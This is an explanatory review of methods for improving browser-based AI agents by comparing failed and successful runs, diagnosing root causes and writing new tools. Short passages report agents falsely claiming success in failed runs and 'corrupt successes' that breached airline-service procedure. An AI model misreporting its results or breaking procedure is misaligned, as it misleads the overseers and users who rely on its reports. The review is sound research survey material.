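# Learning New Tools for Web Agents from Failed Runs

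## Web agents, their recorded runs, and the loop from failure to tool

A web agent uses a language model, called the base model, to operate a browser and carry out plain-language requests, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo, posting a question to a forum, or changing the price on a listing. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It turns each page into input for the model, sends the model's chosen action to the browser, keeps notes from step to step, and determines when a run is over.

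Reworking the harness can change an agent's results a lot, even when the base model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) ran one base model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 300 browser tasks in two harnesses. The model completed 30.3% of the tasks in one and 48.0% in the other. The two setups also handled audio and video differently, and Kerboua and colleagues warn against crediting such gaps to any single part.

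One way to improve the harness is to learn from failed runs. A person or program compares a failed run with a successful run of the same task, works out why they diverged, and writes the fix as code that the agent can call from then on. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined these steps into one cycle in *Recon-Act*. They call the system self-evolving, but people performed two of its five roles, including the one that finds the cause of each failure.

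### What the agent receives and what it can do

In each turn of a run, the harness gives the model an observation of the browser, the model replies with one action, and the browser executes it. The changed page becomes the next observation. Much of the field still follows the design that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out in *WebArena*, where an observation consists of the page's URL, the open tabs and the content of the active tab.

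That content can take several forms. The raw HTML is complete but very long. The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page's structure, meant for assistive software such as screen readers. It lists each useful element with its role (such as a link or a button), its text and its properties. The harness puts a number in front of every element, so a button appears as `[1582] Add to Cart` and the model presses it by writing `click [1582]`. Picking from a numbered list is much easier than guessing pixel coordinates. In *VisualWebArena*, Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to screenshots. A script draws a numbered box around each clickable element, and the model refers to the number.

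Plain page text keeps an agent's input short but is often not enough for navigation. In *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents that could act in the browser but read only cleaned text did worse at navigation than agents with fuller observations, because text extraction tends to discard the structure that buttons and input fields depend on. An agent with both clean text and the accessibility tree completed 74.0% of a 100-task sample, against an average of 54.7% for the purpose-built navigation agents, but it used about seven times as much input per call. When the agent could also search stored pages for matching lines, success at navigation fell again. The search could find the right words without showing which control to press.

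The actions imitate a mouse and keyboard. The agent can click an element, hover over it, type into it, press a key combination, scroll, open, close or switch tabs, go back or forward, and go to an address. Another action ends the run and, if the task was a question, returns an answer. Newer benchmarks add a few more actions, such as transcribing audio and extracting frames from a video in WebArena-Pro, but the core set has barely changed since 2023.

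### The recorded run

Write down every observation and action in order, and the result is a trajectory:

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T), \qquad r(\tau) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model chose in response, and $r$ is an evaluator's judgment of whether the run completed its task. The evaluator can be a program, a model or a person. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a trajectory slightly differently, as a sequence of actions, each paired with the resulting feedback, followed by a final answer. In a browser the feedback is mostly the next page, so the difference matters little.

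Koh and colleagues treat the browser as a partially observable process, because the page displays only part of the site's full state, which includes its database. A trajectory can therefore contain a click on "Save" but no evidence that the site saved anything, which is a reason to log more than the sequence of actions. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) logged the instruction, the address, a simplified copy of the page, the chosen action, whether the browser executed it, and screenshots from before and after for each step. The verdict is a single bit given at the end of the run, so it doesn't show which of twenty-odd actions caused a failure.

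### Why single clicks are fragile

One task in VisualWebArena is "Buy the least expensive red blanket from the 'Blankets & Throws' category." An agent with only clicks and keystrokes may need about ten actions to do this: open the right menu, click the category, find the control that sorts by price, pick the option, check that the cheapest items come first, scroll until something red appears, open it, choose the colour, add it to the cart and check out. If each action had an independent 95% chance of being right and the agent never corrected a mistake, it would complete the task about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Agents do correct some mistakes, so this calculation is simplified, but it explains how a model that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail many tasks.

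Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 failed runs of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and assigned each run one primary cause. In 32 runs the agent scrolled up and down without extracting anything new. In 9 it issued an action that the browser could not execute, in 7 it repeated the same action in the same state, and in 4 it clicked and nothing changed. These 52 failures concern the handling of the page more than the meaning of the request, though endless scrolling may well be a symptom of not knowing where to look. Another 8 runs left a form or an edit unfinished. In one case, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but stopped before running it. The subtitle of *WebFovea* (2026), a study of vision-based agents on live websites, is "When the Model Is Right but the Click Is Wrong", which fits many of these failures.

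A tool is a named piece of code that the agent can call in place of such a series of actions. For the blanket, the tool could be a function `sort_by_price(order)` that works out the address of the category page with the cheapest items first and loads it. One call replaces the search for the sort control, and the code does the same thing every time. He and colleagues steered their own tools toward loading an address directly because they consider exploration by clicking less dependable. Their list of tools includes a price sorter for the shopping site.

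The model still has to judge which blanket is red and call the function on the right page. The code also assumes that the site forms its URLs in a certain way, so a redesign that would only slow down an agent that clicks can break the tool.

### WebArena and VisualWebArena as tests

Most of the evidence on web agents comes from two benchmarks and their descendants. WebArena consists of working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration system, plus a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Researchers host the sites themselves, so the pages stay the same from one experiment to the next. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. For example, "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" yields several tasks as the blanks change.

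VisualWebArena keeps the shop and the forum, adds a classified ads site, and has 910 tasks that all require looking at images. About a quarter of the tasks include an image in the request. Forty-six tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those only if it stops and explains why.

Both benchmarks check the result rather than comparing the agent's clicks with a reference solution, so the agent can take any route, including using a tool. For questions, Zhou and colleagues check the answer in one of three ways. It must match the reference exactly, contain certain strings, or be judged by a language model to mean the same thing as the reference (so "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both count). For tasks that change something, a small program inspects the site. If the task was to ask a forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the latest post, checks that its address is in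 the `nyc` forum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC". In the blanket task, it opens the most recent order and looks for a particular product code and the word "Red".

Koh and colleagues added image checks. For a task such as adding a man's shirt to a wish list, a vision model checks whether the product photo shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. Other tasks use a numerical measure of how similar two images are.

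People completed 78.24% of the tasks they tried on WebArena and 88.70% on VisualWebArena. The best agent in the original WebArena experiments used GPT-4 and completed 14.41%. That gap has since closed on WebArena, where the agent in *cotomi Act* (2026) completed 80.4% of the 179 tasks in the human comparison set and 75.7% of all 812 tasks. On the newer WebArena-Pro, which has 20 sites, the best agents reached 62.3% in November 2026.

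The automatic verdicts are not fully reliable. Gan and colleagues reviewed failed GPT 5.5 runs by hand in four settings, and in each they found successes that the evaluator had missed. Counting these would raise the success rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points. Some were correct answers in the wrong format. The *cotomi Act* team found both successes marked as failures and failures marked as successes, and had three annotators check every verdict. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a later release, WebArena-Verified, which tries to fix this with audited tasks and reference answers and with deterministic evaluators. When a method learns from failed runs, a correct run with a verdict of 0 sends someone looking for a fault that does not exist.

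Kerboua and colleagues point out that both benchmarks retain state across tasks, so an item that one run leaves in the cart can spoil a later run. This is a problem for any method that attempts the same task repeatedly. Tasks from the same template are also similar, so a tool written for one will often help with the others, and a score over all of them can make the tool look more general than it is.

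### Three ways to improve an agent

The most direct way to improve a web agent is to retrain its base model, either on recorded trajectories or by reinforcement learning, which shifts the model's weights toward whatever earned a reward. Retraining works well. The Pro model in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), trained on large amounts of recorded experience, completed 73.3% of the WebArena tasks that change a site's state and 75.4% of those that retrieve information. But retraining requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power, and what the model learns is spread across parameters that nobody can read or edit one lesson at a time.

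Written lessons take far less compute than retraining, because the harness adds advice to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gan and colleagues tested a version of this by giving GPT 5.5 short guides to useful routes and required fields. With up to 25 actions per task, it completed 63 of 165 tasks with the guides and 57 without, by the human-corrected count. With the guides, 20 tasks went from failure to success and 14 went from success to failure, a difference that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.39). On the 20 newly solved tasks, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, so good advice seems to reduce wandering. An incomplete guide could also lead the agent quickly to the wrong page, and even with perfect advice the model must still choose every click.

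With a new tool, the harness takes over some of the clicks. Xu and colleagues also distinguish between systems that store verbal lessons from failures and systems that turn experience into new executable tools. The distinction is a little blurry in practice: what Recon-Act counts as tools, for instance, includes some code that only returns advice.

Storing notes and storing code both have well-known precedents from 2023. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), an Actor attempts a task and an Evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, a Self-Reflection model writes down what to do differently, and the Actor reads this note before its next try. In one text-game task, to examine a mug with a desk lamp, the agent took the mug, lost track of the lamp and failed. It then wrote a note to go to desk 1 and find the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded. With such notes the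 agent solved 130 of 134 household tasks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site and the closest thing in the study to a web agent's work, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because they saw no sign of improvement. *Voyager*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), stored code instead of notes. Its agent played Minecraft by writing small programs and revising them after errors. It added a program to its skill library only after a separate GPT-4 check confirmed that the program had achieved its task. In a fresh world with unfamiliar tasks, the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 26 to 36 without it. Wang and colleagues preferred code to low-level commands because one program can represent a long sequence of actions and call other programs.

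### Recon-Act's cycle

Recon-Act also writes tools as code, but for the browser, and unlike Voyager it starts from tasks that the agent fails. Its Reconnaissance Team (Analyst and Coder) studies the failures and produces tools, and its Action Team (Master, Tool Manager and Execution Agent) uses them on tasks. Three of the five roles are automated, and all three ran on GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model.

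| Role | Performed by | Takes in | Passes on | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A person | Failed and successful trajectories, browser context | Cause of the failure and a specification for a tool | Training only |
| Coder | GPT-5-Chat | The specification | Code, with a request to register it | Training only |
| Tool Manager | A person | The code and the existing toolset | A new or updated tool | Updates in training only |
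| Master | GPT-5-Chat | The user's request and the current page | The choice of a tool, or of none | Training and use |
| Execution Agent | GPT-5-Chat | The request, the page and any hint | One browser action | Training and use |

Training begins with fewer than ten tasks per site, which He and colleagues wrote by hand. Each must be a task that the system cannot currently solve but that already has a successful trajectory to compare with the failed one.

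The cycle has four stages. In the rollout, the Action Team attempts a task and produces a trajectory. In the evaluation, an evaluator judges the trajectory and, if it failed, assigns an error category. In the generation stage, the Analyst goes through the failed and the successful run step by step, and can call a few simple reconnaissance tools that fetch the page's address, its images or a text list of its numbered elements. The Analyst then infers a cause and specifies a tool, which the Coder writes. In the format that He and colleagues fixed beforehand, every tool accepts the same broad set of arguments, ignores those it does not need, and returns a string. In the update, the Tool Manager registers the code as a new tool or merges it into an existing one. The Action Team immediately receives the tool's description and attempts the task again.

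In one example from the classifieds site, the agent kept selecting the wrong picture because the thumbnails in the list view were too small for the model to tell apart. Guided by the example trajectories, He and colleagues switched the page to a grid view, which enlarges the pictures. The grid page's address is the list page's address with a fixed piece of text added at the end, so a tool can load the grid directly and the agent need not find the toggle. Adding that text is trivial to code, but it is harder to notice that small thumbnails were the problem, which He and colleagues say an automated Analyst should learn to do.

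Training on a single task ends when the evaluator accepts the new trajectory. Training as a whole ends when the Reconnaissance Team can find nothing more to add or change, or when accuracy on the training tasks has not risen after several tool updates in a row. If the Analyst is a person, the first condition is met when that person runs out of ideas. The second condition uses the same tasks that prompted the tools, so it cannot detect a tool that makes the agent worse at other tasks.

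After training, the system no longer uses the Reconnaissance Team, and the toolset is frozen. At each step the Master reads the request and the page and picks a tool, and a hard-coded router dispatches the call. A tool registered in Hint mode returns information, such as the date of a post, which the Execution Agent considers when choosing the action. A tool registered in Decision mode returns an action, which the system executes unchanged. He and colleagues reserve Decision mode for tools that behave consistently, which is prudent because no model reviews the action before it reaches the page. If the Master picks no tool, or the call fails, the Execution Agent chooses from the full range of clicks and keystrokes, as an ordinary web agent would. In this configuration Recon-Act completed 36.48% of VisualWebArena, a record in 2025 that open models in the comparison table of *WebChallenger*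 (2026) have since passed.

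## Comparing a failed run with a successful one

A failed run may contain thirty actions and end in a single score of 0. A successful run of the same task helps narrow down the cause, because an action that both runs share is unlikely to explain on its own why only one failed. The comparison has four steps: obtain a successful run, align it with the failed one, find where they diverge, and state which difference matters.

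### Lining up the runs

Matching runs by step number rarely works, since one agent may need three clicks where another needs one. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) matched runs by page state instead. They built ten websites modelled on real ones that log each run as a series of meaningful events, such as submitting a search or opening an item. The six agents they tested needed 1.5 to 2.7 clicks, keystrokes or scrolls per event.

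A logged state has two parts:

$$s = (s^p, s^i)$$

Here $s^p$ is the agent's position in the interface (the address, the search and filter settings, any open dialog), and $s^i$ is the information about items that the site has shown the agent, such as a price or a seller. Two runs line up wherever they reach the same state, however they got there, because on these sites what happens next depends only on the state and the action. Chung and colleagues define the bifurcation point as the last state that the runs share before they diverge.

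The type of failure depends on what each run does next. A "commit" is the action meant to complete the task, such as adding an item to the cart. If the two next actions differ and neither is a commit, the failed run took a wrong branch. If the successful run commits and the failed run carries on, the failed run missed its chance to finish. If the failed run commits while the successful one is still looking, the failure is a premature commit.

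For every agent, the most common wrong branch was opening the wrong item's page, which made up 33% to 79% of first wrong steps. After the point where it should have finished, OpenAI's computer-use agent used 64% of its extra actions to open more items, while two smaller agents used 48% of theirs to move between pages. Agents that committed prematurely had usually skipped looking at an item or visiting another page. A check before the final action might stop a premature commit, but it would do little to help an agent that can't find the right item.

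This alignment is exact because the sites generate their pages from the logged state. Ordinary websites don't give outsiders such a log, and their pages may load late or change between visits, so anyone comparing runs there must approximate the state from the address and the visible content. Chung and colleagues also left out direct navigation to an address, the preferred action in Recon-Act's tools.

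Matching by subgoal is coarser but works better when the runs take different routes. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares coding agents on real bug reports. It divides each run into five phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, forming a plan, making the first significant change, and testing it. If the test fails and the agent tries again, it counts the new attempt as another pass through the same phases.

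In one bug, Pylint, a program that checks Python code, disregarded the user's list of files to ignore when it searched folders recursively. Two agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, both understood the problem, but their first edits differed. OpenHands changed the method that finds files so that it could read the user's settings. SWE-agent did not, and its first edit made Pylint ignore every file. It then spent its time on debugging and new test cases. The two logs differ on almost every line, but comparing them by phase shows only one difference that matters. For a shopping task, the phases might be finding the category, narrowing the list, opening an item and buying it.

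### Where the successful run comes from

A person can demonstrate the task, even if the agent has never solved it, but people are slow and expensive, and they see pages differently from a model. Someone who recognises a tiny picture at a glance will simply click it, and the agent can't copy that demonstration. People also choose which tasks to demonstrate, and this affects which faults are found. He et al. wrote Recon-Act's training tasks with the coverage of their target benchmark in mind, which probably made the resulting tools fit that benchmark better than other sites.

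Human demonstrations are not clearly better than an agent's own runs as a source of notes. For *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people who did not know WebArena to browse its sites for three hours and devise tasks they considered important. The researchers removed tasks that overlapped with the test and had people record correct runs of the rest, which a model condensed into notes about pages and procedures. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 33.4% of WebArena with those notes, 33.2% with notes from its own earlier attempts, and 24.3% with neither. The study did not pair failures with successes, so its result only concerns how useful the runs are as a source of notes.

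A stronger model can also supply the successful run. Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) did this for *JEF-Hinter*, a system that turns old runs into written advice. They added GPT-5 runs to some of their data so that each task would have at least one success. This is cheap and needs no annotators. The drawback is that the stronger model may have succeeded because it reads or reasons better, in which case the comparison will show a real difference that no new tool can remove.

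A retry keeps the model, the harness and the instruction the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran one GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser work. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so about 42% of the tasks produced both successful and failed runs to compare.

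Retrying helps most on tasks the agent can occasionally solve. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$). If the chance is zero, more attempts won't help. He and colleagues train on tasks that the system can't currently solve, so retrying is least useful on the tasks where a missing tool is most likely to be the problem.

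The two runs may also have diverged for no instructive reason. Even after Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, OpenCUA, an open model, completed 25.9% of the tasks on average but only 18.0% in all three attempts. Purely cosmetic changes to the screen reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%. Some instructions were ambiguous, and when the researchers rewrote them to specify what counted as success, GPT-5's average rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. An agent that failed an ambiguous task may have followed a reasonable interpretation that the evaluator did not accept, in which case the instruction needs to be clearer.

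Finally, the success can come from another version of the agent, such as one with an older prompt or a different harness. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 completed 34% of a set of command-line tasks in one harness and 45% in another, so a change of harness can be enough to produce such pairs. If the versions differ in one respect, that difference is the most likely cause. If they differ in several, the comparison can't show which one mattered. The better version may also have relied on an action or a view of the page that the other lacks, which can itself point to a missing tool. Majgaonkar and colleagues' three coding agents differed in both base model and design, so their case studies can show where two runs diverged but not which feature of the agents was responsible.

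### The grid view, step by step

In Recon-Act's classifieds case, the agent kept choosing the wrong picture in list view, so He and colleagues switched the page to grid view. Lining up the failed and successful runs doesn't settle what to learn from them, because several true statements describe the difference. The failed run chose the wrong element number, but numbers change from page to page, so that fact doesn't help elsewhere. The successful run included a click on the layout switch, which is closer to a remedy but doesn't show when to use it. The useful statement is that the pictures were too small for the model to tell apart, which explains the wrong choice and applies to any listing page with small pictures. Recon-Act suggests describing the resulting tool in the same terms, as one that enlarges images when they are too small.

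The Analyst may need more than the recorded run to notice that the pictures were too small. Each of Recon-Act's reconnaissance tools can answer a different question here. The text list of numbered elements can confirm that the right listing was on the page and had a number, so the agent could have chosen it. The image shows how little detail the model received, and comparing the address before and after the switch shows how code can load the grid directly. He and colleagues intend reconnaissance for when a task is going badly or looks infeasible.

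Chung and colleagues would call this failure a wrong branch, because the agent opened the wrong item. Their log would identify the exact step but not the reason for the mistake, because it doesn't record thumbnail size. An Analyst needs to know where the failed and successful runs diverge and to see the page as the model received it.

The case is an illustration, not a measured result. He and colleagues describe it while discussing future work, and they don't compare success rates with and without the grid. None of the eleven tools they list is described as switching to the grid.

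### One run or two: the AgentFixer experiment

In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the second run helps. They studied CUGA, an IBM system in which several specialised agents plan, write code and assemble an answer. CUGA attempted 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, with three base models. It solved 14 tasks with GPT-4o, 10 with Mistral Medium and 8 with Llama 4 Maverick.

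On 13 of the tasks, at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, which gave 26 pairs of runs. Mulian and colleagues built two diagnostic tools on GPT-4o. One received only the failed run and had to locate the failure, explain its root cause and recommend a fix. The other had a similar prompt but received both runs and also had to list the main differences between them. The researchers then read the two diagnoses for each pair. The two-run diagnosis explained the failure better in 12 pairs and about equally well in the other 14.

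In one task, a user who had posted a question about a T-shirt wanted to know whether anyone reported the colour fading after the first wash. The diagnosis from the failed run alone was that the agent that plans the code had produced no output. When the successful run was included, the diagnosis was that an earlier planner had searched for product reviews instead of replies to the user's question. Another task asked how many days remained on a Spotify subscription, rounded to the nearest number. The diagnosis from the failed run alone was an error by the agent that writes the final answer, but the comparison traced the wrong answer to the rounding in the code. In both cases, the comparison changed the diagnosis from a late symptom to an error a developer could correct.

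The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. With three models, every task with mixed results yields two pairs that share a run, so the 26 pairs are not independent. The successful and failed runs in each pair also came from different models, so some of the differences may reflect the models more than the situation. The researchers judged the explanations by hand, and the paper mentions neither blinding nor a second rater. They did not apply the 26 diagnoses and rerun the tasks, so "better" here means only that an explanation convinced the people who read it.

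Mulian and colleagues did go on to change CUGA and test it on 204 GitLab tasks from WebArena. The changes came from their wider set of diagnostic checks, not specifically from the paired comparisons. They were edits to prompts, and none was a new tool. The researchers corrected worked examples that contradicted the guidelines, made variable names consistent, and added instructions and examples for planning, answering, acting and breaking down tasks. With the full set of edits and three attempts per task, the share solved rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama and from 35% to 42% with Mistral. Mulian and colleagues also counted the tasks gained and lost after refinement:

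| Base model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 12 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 74 | 8 | 2 |

All three models gained more than they lost. A sign test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.01 for GPT-4o, 0.08 for Llama and 0.11 for Mistral, so only GPT-4o's gain is hard to attribute to chance. For GPT-4o and Llama, the counts match the scores from an intermediate set of edits. For Mistral, they imply a rise from about 37% to 40%, which doesn't match the reported 35% and 42%.

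### When the comparison misleads

Many tasks have more than one good solution, so a failed run may depart from the reference run long before it goes wrong. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares coding runs with several successful runs at once. It merges at least five passing runs of the same task into a branching diagram, in which equivalent actions share a node and different strategies form separate branches. A step counts as a departure only if it leaves every known branch.

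A diagram merged from few runs penalises valid strategies that those runs lack, while one merged from many becomes permissive. Sahoo and colleagues also tried a simpler method, matching each run to the single success it most resembled. This separated passing from failing runs slightly better than the merged diagram did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.805 against 0.766 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The merged diagram is more useful for finding where a run went wrong. If an Analyst has several successes but can use only one, the one most similar to the failure seems a sensible choice, since it leaves the fewest irrelevant differences to explain.

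The successful run may itself be a poor model. Sahoo and colleagues classified 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as Lucky Passes, in which the code passed its tests but the agent got there by a weak process, such as repeated blind attempts or a partial fix that the tests did not catch. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The label depends on a score threshold that the researchers set, and 15 of the 122 turned out to be valid but unusual solutions. Even so, a lesson drawn from a lucky run is likely to include the flaws in its process.

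Some successes also break rules that the evaluator doesn't check. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a language model flagged 32 GPT-5 runs that had earned full reward on airline customer-service tasks, and closer analysis confirmed a breach of procedure in 30, which the study calls corrupt successes. In some, the agent had handed the customer to human staff unnecessarily. If a corrupt success served as the reference, a tool based on it could repeat the breach on every later task.

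*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term *false success* for a run that the evaluator marks as failed although the agent said it had finished the job. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of the failed command-line runs they studied. An agent's own report is therefore a bad way to pick the reference run.

Even with a sound reference, a difference between two runs need not be the cause of the failure, so the decisive step still has to be identified. Of 610 successful runs in Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. An Analyst who treats every mistake in the failed run as a candidate cause will include many that agents recover from in successful runs. The most visible difference is also often a late consequence of an earlier error, since an error could take around ten steps to show.

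Changing only the suspected cause and rerunning the task is the natural way to check it. One success is weak evidence if the agent sometimes succeeds without the change. An agent that solves a task in 40% of attempts has a 40% chance of passing one rerun with a useless fix, and about a 6% chance of passing three in a row ($0.4^3 \approx 0.06$).

### When every run failed

Even without a successful run for comparison, the record of a failed run can reveal faults that leave visible signs. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, describe an agent on the simulated shop WebShop that pressed "Buy Now" from a read-only tab of a product page. The site repeatedly rejected the action because the agent first had to return to the main product page, and the agent ran out of steps without correcting the mistake. Their system can learn a fact about how a site behaves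 from a single trajectory, but it derives a full procedure for a type of task only from successful trajectories. This distinction is sensible because a rejected click is good evidence that the click doesn't work there, but it doesn't show how to reach the checkout.

JEF-Hinter applies the idea to web agents more broadly. A language model called the hinter reads one run, a pair or a larger set, and writes short pieces of advice. JEF-Hinter gives priority to pairs in which one run scored higher, but it can also use two failures, which can be worthwhile because one failed run may have got past the point where the other stopped. AutoGuide, an earlier method that Nekoei and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, requires a success and a failure, so it produces nothing for a task with only failures.

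A full web run is too long to read comfortably. The text of a single page can exceed 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and a run may have more than twenty steps. JEF-Hinter first asks a model to pick out critical steps, such as an important choice, a repeated mistake or an interaction with a key element. The hinter then receives

$$P^{\text{zoom}}_{\tau} = \{z, a, r\}_{1:T} \cup \{x\}_{t^*:t^*+\Delta}$$

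where $z$ is the agent's written reasoning, $a$ its actions, $r$ the rewards and $x$ the page observations. In other words, the hinter sees the reasoning, actions and rewards for all $T$ steps, but page content only from a critical step $t^*$ and the $\Delta$ steps after it. This removes 80–95% of the input. The system files each hint under a short description of the situation it came from, so that an agent with a similar goal can retrieve it.

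One hint concerned a scrolling list from which the agent had to select several items. Without advice, the agent often used plain clicks, each of which cleared the previous selection. The hint was to hold Ctrl, or Cmd on a Mac, while clicking. Nekoei and colleagues cite this as an example of a decisive step that the system picks out of recorded runs. If no recorded run contains the right action, the hinter has to infer it, which is harder on a site with unusual controls.

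With GPT-5-mini as both agent and hinter, the hints raised average reward from 0.61 to 0.68 on WorkArena-L1, a set of tasks in enterprise software. On WebArena-Lite the score rose from 0.32 to 0.34, a gain within the standard error of 0.03. Human-written notes for 16 especially hard WorkArena goals raised the score to 0.66, so the automatic hints compared well with a small set of human notes.

Nekoei and colleagues also report gains on tasks where the original agent had failed every time, and they take this as evidence that agents can learn from failures alone. The overall scores don't isolate that effect, because they reflect hints from failures, successes and pairs of runs together. In another test, with GPT-5 in both roles, hints from one complete run raised the WorkArena score from 0.661 to 0.715, while hints from the critical steps of two runs raised it to 0.770. Adding a second run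 may have helped, as it did in the AgentFixer experiment, but giving the hinter only the critical steps may also have contributed.

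## Inferring the cause of a failure

Comparing a failed run with a successful one usually turns up several differences, most of them harmless. Before writing a tool, someone has to work out which step caused the failure and why the agent took it. Researchers have studied the first question much more than the second. Models now find the step reliably in short runs with a planted error, but in long runs that failed naturally they are wrong more often than right.

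### The decisive step

Most later work uses the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run, replace one wrong action with a right one, keep everything before it, and let the later actions adapt. If the task now succeeds, the wrong action was decisive. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. With $r$ again as the evaluator's verdict, the decisive step is

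$$t^* = \min\{\,t : r(\tau) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ r(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}$$

where $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with the action at step $t$ corrected.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, the browsing agent retrieved a table with one of the rankings. At step 16, another agent compared the two lists, but it left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below the top ten. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six, and the error became visible to the evaluator. The table from step 12 contained the right entry, so step 16 is the decisive step. Correcting the answer at step 19 would also have rescued the run, which is why the definition needs the rule about the earliest error.

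The definition assumes that the agent does everything right after the correction. A real agent may go on to fail for some other reason, or may succeed without any correction. For a real agent it makes more sense to compare success rates:

$$\Delta_t = P(r = 1 \mid a_t \text{ corrected}) - P(r = 1 \mid a_t \text{ kept})$$

Both probabilities are conditioned on the same situation just before step $t$. If the agent usually recovers from an early mistake, $\Delta_t$ is small at that step, and a tool that prevents the mistake will help little.

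Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, raise a related objection to Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which typically marks the first mistake in a run even though newer models often correct such mistakes themselves. They therefore look for the error whose consequences best explain the failure, even if it came later in the run. For the purpose of writing new tools, I expect the earlier error to be more useful if the agent never recovered from it, since everything that followed may have resulted from it.

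### From the decisive step to the root cause

Locating the decisive step in a failed run does not explain why the agent went wrong there. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of cause. The immediate cause directly triggers the failure, the proximate cause is a recent decision that made it possible, and the root cause is the underlying problem that began the chain. For example, a run that fails at step 15 may have gone wrong at step 3.

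One of the examples in "Learning New Tools for Web Agents from Failed Runs" is an agent that tries to check out of an online shop with no payment method on the account. The immediate cause of the failure is the shop's refusal. The proximate cause is the agent's decision to check out without looking at the payment settings. The root cause could be that nothing in the agent's prompt or toolset makes it verify what a purchase requires. Retrying the checkout is a natural response to the immediate cause, but it would fail again. A function that checks the cart, address and payment method before every purchase would address the root cause and help with other orders too.

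In Recon-Act's grid-view case, the decisive step was the click on the wrong listing. A programmer who knew only that, and not that the thumbnails were too small, might write a better function for clicking on listings. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes the general point that locating a failure does not explain it or show that a proposed change would fix it.

One can always ask "why" again. The thumbnails were small because the site opens in list view, and it opens in list view because someone designed it that way. If the goal is to make tools, it makes sense to stop at the first cause that a change to the harness can remove.

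### Which causes call for new code

Published taxonomies mostly sort failures by what the agent did. Bi and colleagues use one with ten types in three groups. Reasoning failures include ignoring an instruction and overlooking information from earlier in the run. Control-flow failures are stopping too early, continuing too long, and looping. Action failures are choosing a tool that doesn't fit the agent's own reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly, and hitting an error during execution.

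These types help someone search a long log, but "loop" doesn't tell a programmer what to build. An agent may press a button repeatedly because the button is broken, because a script failed to report that the click had worked, or because the model has no better idea. The following sorting is closer to the decision a toolmaker faces:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Can new code fix it? |
|---|---|---|
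| Missing tool | The agent knows what it needs but must use a long series of clicks, or cannot get the information at all | Yes |
| Faulty tool | A correct call returns an error or a wrong result | Yes, by repairing the existing tool |
| Missing knowledge | The agent guesses at a site's rules or where a page is | Sometimes, though a written note may be enough |
| Poor strategy | The agent searches in the wrong place or stops early, in run after run | Sometimes, with a check before stopping or a loop-breaker |
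| Random slip | The agent usually gets the same step right | Rarely; a retry is cheaper |
| Broken website | The right action fails for people too | No, unless there is a safe way around the fault |
| Wrong evaluator | The result satisfies the request but the verdict is 0 | No; the evaluator needs correcting |

The categories overlap. For example, a fact about a site's URLs can go in the prompt or in a function that loads the right page. The function is usually better if the agent needs the fact often.

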